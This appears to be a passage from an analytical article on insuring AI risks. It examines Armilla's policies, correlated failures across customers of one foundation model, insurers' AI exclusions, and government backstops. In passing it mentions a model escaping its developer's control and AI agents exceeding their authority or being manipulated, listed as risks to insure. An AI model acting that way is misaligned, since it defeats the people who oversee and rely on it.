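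Trout's model is nuclear power, which has both kinds of insurer. By the 1970s, with very little data, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which Trout says was within the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time gave a figure of one in 20,000. But he concedes that insurers do badly when nobody has imagined the danger, as with the attacks of September 11, 2001. The comparison also makes the mutual look more promising than it may be for AI, because electric utilities mostly served separate territories and lost little by inspecting each other's plants, whereas AI developers would have to show their weaknesses to rivals.

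Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, had earlier proposed that the government act as insurer of last resort. Developers would pay a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and on how dangerous experts thought the model would be. The experts would include the developers, who know most but want low fees. To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay respondents whose answers proved more common than the group had predicted. Under this method, honesty is the best strategy if most others are honest. He would also consider ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee. No government could compensate anyone for human extinction, so for the worst outcomes the fee would work as a tax on risk, and the proceeds could pay for safety research.

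Yoshua Bengio, Ramakrishnan's former collaborator, has also called for compulsory insurance. Trout argues that it should be compulsory because overconfident companies buy too little cover when they can choose. A voluntary policy like Armilla's would miss many of the developers who most need an outside check.

### What a US$25 million policy can do

Armilla can fairly reply that it has different customers. It sells to businesses that deploy AI and to companies that build products with it, and Dawson and Wahl note that the leading laboratories may be able to insure themselves. A policy for a hospital's billing software can be useful without covering bioterrorism. If Armilla's testing leads to fewer wrong bills and fewer biased hiring decisions, that is a benefit that Trout's mandate would not provide. The criticism is fairer when applied to Ramakrishnan's stated aim of making AI safer "for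 everyone".

The US$25 million limit restricts what Armilla can do about catastrophes, whatever its policy includes or excludes. If a safeguard cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would be worth $1 million a year to society. But it would save the insurers only $25,000 a year, because they would pay at most $25 million for the disaster, so they would have little reason to insist on it.

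Trout and colleagues suggest that policies like Armilla's may still help indirectly. They call insurance for everyday uses of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) the "proving ground" for insuring the companies that develop the underlying models. They think the main value of today's small policies may be what insurers learn from them. Some of that knowledge should carry over, such as which tests predict failures and which auditors do careful work. But claims over misquoted refunds will give insurers very little information about how often a model might escape its developer's control.

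## Failures that strike many customers at once, and insurers' reluctance

An insurer can price every customer correctly and still go bankrupt if too many of them claim in the same year.

### Why a pool needs independent losses

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the failures are independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about $3 million and exceeds $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If instead all the customers build on one foundation model and fail only when it does, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other.

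Most portfolios would fall between these extremes. In the middle row below, each customer has a 0.9% chance of a separate failure, and there is a 0.1% chance of a fault that hits everyone.

| Source of the risk | Expected yearly cost | Standard deviation | Chance of a $1 billion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate failures only | $10 million | $3 million | Practically none |
| Nine-tenths separate, one-tenth shared | $10 million | $32 million | 1 in 1,000 |
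| One shared model | $10 million | $99 million | 1 in 100 |

Selling more policies makes an insurer's costs more predictable only if customers' failures are independent. With 4,000 customers, the standard deviation of the cost falls from 31% of the expected cost to 16% if failures are independent, but stays at about ten times the expected cost if all customers depend on one model.

Shared failures also make insurance expensive, because the insurer must hold enough money to cover the worst year. If investors want a 5% annual return for providing that money, holding $20 million costs $1,000 per customer, and a premium of $11,000 covers both that return and the expected claims. Holding $1 billion costs $50,000 per customer, which raises the premium to $60,000.

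Armilla's coverage limits apply to each customer, not to the total paid across all customers. If a hundred customers each lost the full US$5 million because of the same foundation model, Armilla's carriers would owe US$500 million.

### How many customers would fail together

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses, as CSIS recounts. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply six tests of insurability to this danger. They conclude that dependence on a shared foundation model fails the test of independence, because customers of a faulty model all face claims at once. It also fails the test of affordability, because few customers would pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. Their examples of a shared failure include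 an update that makes a model hallucinate on certain questions and a regulator's order to withdraw a model.

The same paper compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. By its count, Armilla's liability policy covers 30 of the threats and AIUC's rival policy covers 44. Armilla might well pay an individual customer after a shared failure, but the paper identifies no product that covers the combined loss across many companies.

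The researchers took these counts from public materials such as product pages and did not read the contracts. If a page named hallucination, they recorded it as covered, so they describe their totals as an upper bound. This is a serious limitation for Armilla, whose own pages conflict about when the policy pays. The researchers' companion study of 3,054 reported AI incidents found none caused by model drift, although seven products cover it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Reported incidents probably understate drift, since a slow decline in accuracy is much harder to notice than a fake video call.

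Whether shared models are uninsurable depends on how many customers would claim after a fault. CSIS exaggerates when it suggests that a thousand companies using one model amount to "one large insured", because companies ask the model different questions, run different versions of it and check its answers to different degrees. If only 5% of the 1,000 customers in the example claimed after a fault, the insurer would owe $50 million. That is five times its normal yearly cost, but a well-funded insurer could survive it.

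Armilla's policy may be more exposed than most to simultaneous failures, at least where it pays for a measured decline in performance. If a developer's update cut the accuracy of every chatbot built on its model from 95% to 85%, they would all cross the threshold at once, though customers would still have to sue before the insurers owed anything. The warranty excludes model changes, and extending that exclusion to the underlying foundation model would protect the carriers from a bad update but leave customers uninsured against it.

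The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, also assessed these risks in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), using nine criteria that Baruch Berliner of Swiss Re set out in 1982. Generative AI did worst on three: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry (customers know more about their AI than insurers do). CSIS names these three in one passage, but elsewhere lists loss frequency instead of average loss. The association is more optimistic about frequency, and expects enough losses in the medium term for insurers to estimate it.

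The full Geneva Association report calls these verdicts "inherently subjective" and offers them as a basis for discussion. It also finds that businesses use AI in such varied ways that insurers struggle to build a pool of similar risks. That variety makes pricing harder, but it should also limit how many customers one fault can hurt. The report advises insurers to start with small trial products instead of waiting for perfect data, which is close to what Armilla is doing.

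### Armilla's answer

Armilla accepts that shared failures will happen. When Lockton Re and Armilla published *Ready or Not* in February 2026, Lockton Re's announcement quoted Armilla's chief technology officer, Baiju Devani, as saying the challenge "is not whether AI will create systemic risk events, but when". Ramakrishnan's own statement in the announcement was about unclear policies.

The report says that spreading policies across countries and industries gives too little protection when customers use nearly identical systems. It proposes that underwriters also track how many customers depend on each model, how vulnerable the systems are to coordinated attacks, and whether anyone would notice a failure before large liabilities built up. According to Carrier Management (2026), the report's approach includes recording the foundation model and version behind each insured system. Armilla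 is better placed to track these things than an insurer that never asks about AI.

*Ready or Not* also concedes that performance metrics, assessments of risk management and loss histories "become unreliable indicators when applied to AI systemic risk", as quoted by Si (2026) in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*. This weakens Armilla's case, because performance metrics are central to its method. A test can show that a hundred chatbots each work well today, but it gives little indication of the chance that one update will break them all. The report leaves open whether insurers can develop the new methods they need to model such catastrophes.

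Tracking reduces the possible loss only if the insurer also turns customers away. Suppose Armilla's carriers will risk at most $50 million on any one foundation model. They can insure only ten customers per model if they assume every customer could lose the full $5 million, or a hundred if they assume one in ten would. A cautious cap would therefore keep Armilla small, which conflicts with Ramakrishnan's aim of helping businesses adopt AI.

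Armilla does not appear to have published such a cap, or an estimate of what a shared failure would cost. Its carriers may well have set a cap privately. Insurers more broadly are still developing ways to monitor their exposure to the dominant AI platforms, according to the broker Gallagher Re, quoted by The Royal Gazette.

### Permission to exclude AI

Many insurers have prepared to exclude AI from coverage. An American insurer typically files an exclusion with state regulators, who may approve it. But the exclusion affects a customer only once the insurer adds it to that customer's policy, usually at renewal. Much of the alarm about exclusions comes from counting filings and approvals.

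Three insurers' filings to exclude AI claims attracted attention in late 2025. W.R. Berkley proposed the broadest exclusion, which would bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Leung and colleagues count 39 of their 55 threats as excluded under one of Berkley's forms. AIG and Great American also filed exclusions, though AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. Leung and colleagues could confirm from public summaries that only three of the threats were excluded under the group of filings that includes AIG's and Great American's.

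In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers using its forms can add to their commercial general liability policies. CSIS says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April.

CSIS also points to a table of insurance gaps in the Geneva Association's report, in which 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and policy type are marked "excluded". CSIS calls the table a picture of the insurers' retreat, but the association adapted it from a 2023 Aon document that predates these filings. Many of the gaps are also ordinary boundaries between kinds of insurance, since employment practices insurance, for example, isn't meant to cover patent infringement.

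Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that by August 2026 there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. This suggests that insurers were no longer only proposing exclusions, but the count does not show how many customers had lost cover.

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research institute, studied insurers' filings and published their findings in September. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that most insurers had neither included nor excluded AI. The researchers identified these insurers by elimination, so they may have missed exclusions that never appeared in the filings. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* similarly says that insurers are exploring exclusions but that "most are not in force yet".

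At the end of 2026, many insurers have permission to exclude AI and some are doing so, but most policies probably still don't mention it. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). The trend is plausible, but she has a commercial interest in the problem.

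### Is affirmative cover better than silence?

Ramakrishnan wants to address this uncertainty by replacing silent cover with affirmative cover. He said in Armilla's April 2025 launch announcement that silent AI cover could repeat "the early, costly lessons of cyber risk" (Armilla). After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, insurers faced cyber losses under policies that had never mentioned them. Leung and colleagues note that Lloyd's then required insurers to expressly include or exclude cyber in property reinsurance contracts by 2020. Armilla predicts in *Silent AI Is Out, Affirmative Coverage Is In* (2025) that policies will similarly stop being silent about AI.

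The comparison supports Ramakrishnan's forecast better than his advice to buyers. CSIS says people generally agree that today's broad policies cover AI, and American courts usually interpret ambiguous insurance wording in the customer's favour. A company with a silent policy may therefore already have some of the cover that Armilla sells. The Geneva Association found that over 60% of medium-sized and large businesses believed their existing insurance covered generative AI. Some are surely mistaken, but Ramakrishnan would need evidence of refused claims to show that most are.

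His case is stronger for companies that have to prove they are insured. A vendor negotiating with a hospital cannot easily use a policy that doesn't mention AI to show that it is covered for AI mistakes. Armilla adds that technology E&O policies typically exclude liability that a vendor accepts by contract, such as a promise to compensate its customer for AI errors. A policy that explicitly covers AI could help this vendor even if courts would eventually have ruled that its older policy covered the mistakes.

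Exclusions should increase demand for Armilla's insurance, and the company has said so. It announced its higher limit in January 2026 under a headline about traditional insurers retreating from AI. But Verisk's exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which mostly covers injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so they remove little protection against chatbot advice that causes only financial loss. Exclusions in E&O policies matter more, because they remove coverage much closer to what Armilla sells.

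Even then, Armilla's policy may not fill the gap. Suppose an accountant uses AI to draft a tax memo, then makes an unrelated mistake of her own, and the client's lawsuit mentions the AI. An exclusion for any "alleged use" of AI could remove her E&O cover. Armilla's policy, which mostly covers AI underperformance, might not pay either because the AI worked properly. A silent policy would have been better for her. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

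Insurers can also add affirmative cover to existing policies instead of selling it separately. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. This gives customers the clarity Ramakrishnan wants, with less risk of a gap between two policies. In the Geneva Association's survey, businesses most wanted AI cover as part of their cyber insurance, though over 40% also saw a role for standalone policies.

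### Who would pay for a shared failure

Armilla benefits when other insurers exclude AI, but it cannot sell policies without insurers to supply its own capacity. An insurer may reasonably do both, removing AI from its general policies, where it cannot assess the risk, and putting a limited amount of money behind a specialist that inspects each system. But after a large failure that hit many customers at once, demand for AI insurance would probably jump just as Armilla's carriers had their heaviest losses and most reason to withdraw.

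New competitors give buyers more choice. Cowbell launched a policy for small American businesses in November 2026. Its broad trigger includes an AI agent exceeding its authority, giving inaccurate answers or being deliberately manipulated (Bacudo, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, 2026). It covers both the business's own losses and claims from others. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million*, 2026). Such monitoring might catch a shared fault early.

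Having more sellers does not make the losses independent, however. If Armilla, Cowbell and Harbor all insure companies that depend on the same few models, one fault could hit all three. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, so the losses could end up with the same few reinsurers.

Contracts usually limit how much the company that made a faulty model has to pay. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other developers have similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If a customer paid OpenAI $100,000 in that period and its chatbot caused a $2 million loss, the customer could recover at most $100,000. An insurer that paid the claim and then pursued OpenAI in the customer's place would normally face the same limit.

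Developers also have little insurance compared with the claims they face. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. "We don't yet have enough capacity for providers," Kalinich said of the insurance market.

Governments have taken on the largest losses from similar problems. The United States did so for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, after private insurers refused to cover it alone. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism, and the United States created its own terrorism backstop in 2002. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered scheme for catastrophic AI losses that strike many policyholders at once.

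In the example of 1,000 customers who all depend on one model, insurers might pay the first $50 million of a shared failure and the government the other $950 million. Insurers would then need $50 million on hand instead of $1 billion, and premiums could fall substantially. At a 1% yearly chance of failure, the government's expected cost would be $9.5 million a year. Unless the government charged for this protection, taxpayers would be subsidising AI users. Insurers would also have less reason to limit how many of their customers relied on one model.

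CSIS concedes that nuclear power is an imperfect precedent, because Price-Anderson covers only about a hundred reactors under one regulator. Trout's compulsory insurance for AI developers would also apply to a few companies, but a backstop for Armilla's market would have to deal with claims from thousands of businesses. Someone would also have to decide which of those claims came from the shared fault and which from a company's own mistakes.

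Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to come last among six possible solutions, because no AI failure has yet been large enough to force one. They predict that before then, insurers will limit their total payments for shared failures or exclude failures at a model provider altogether. Armilla's carriers could do the same, but its customers would then bear those losses.
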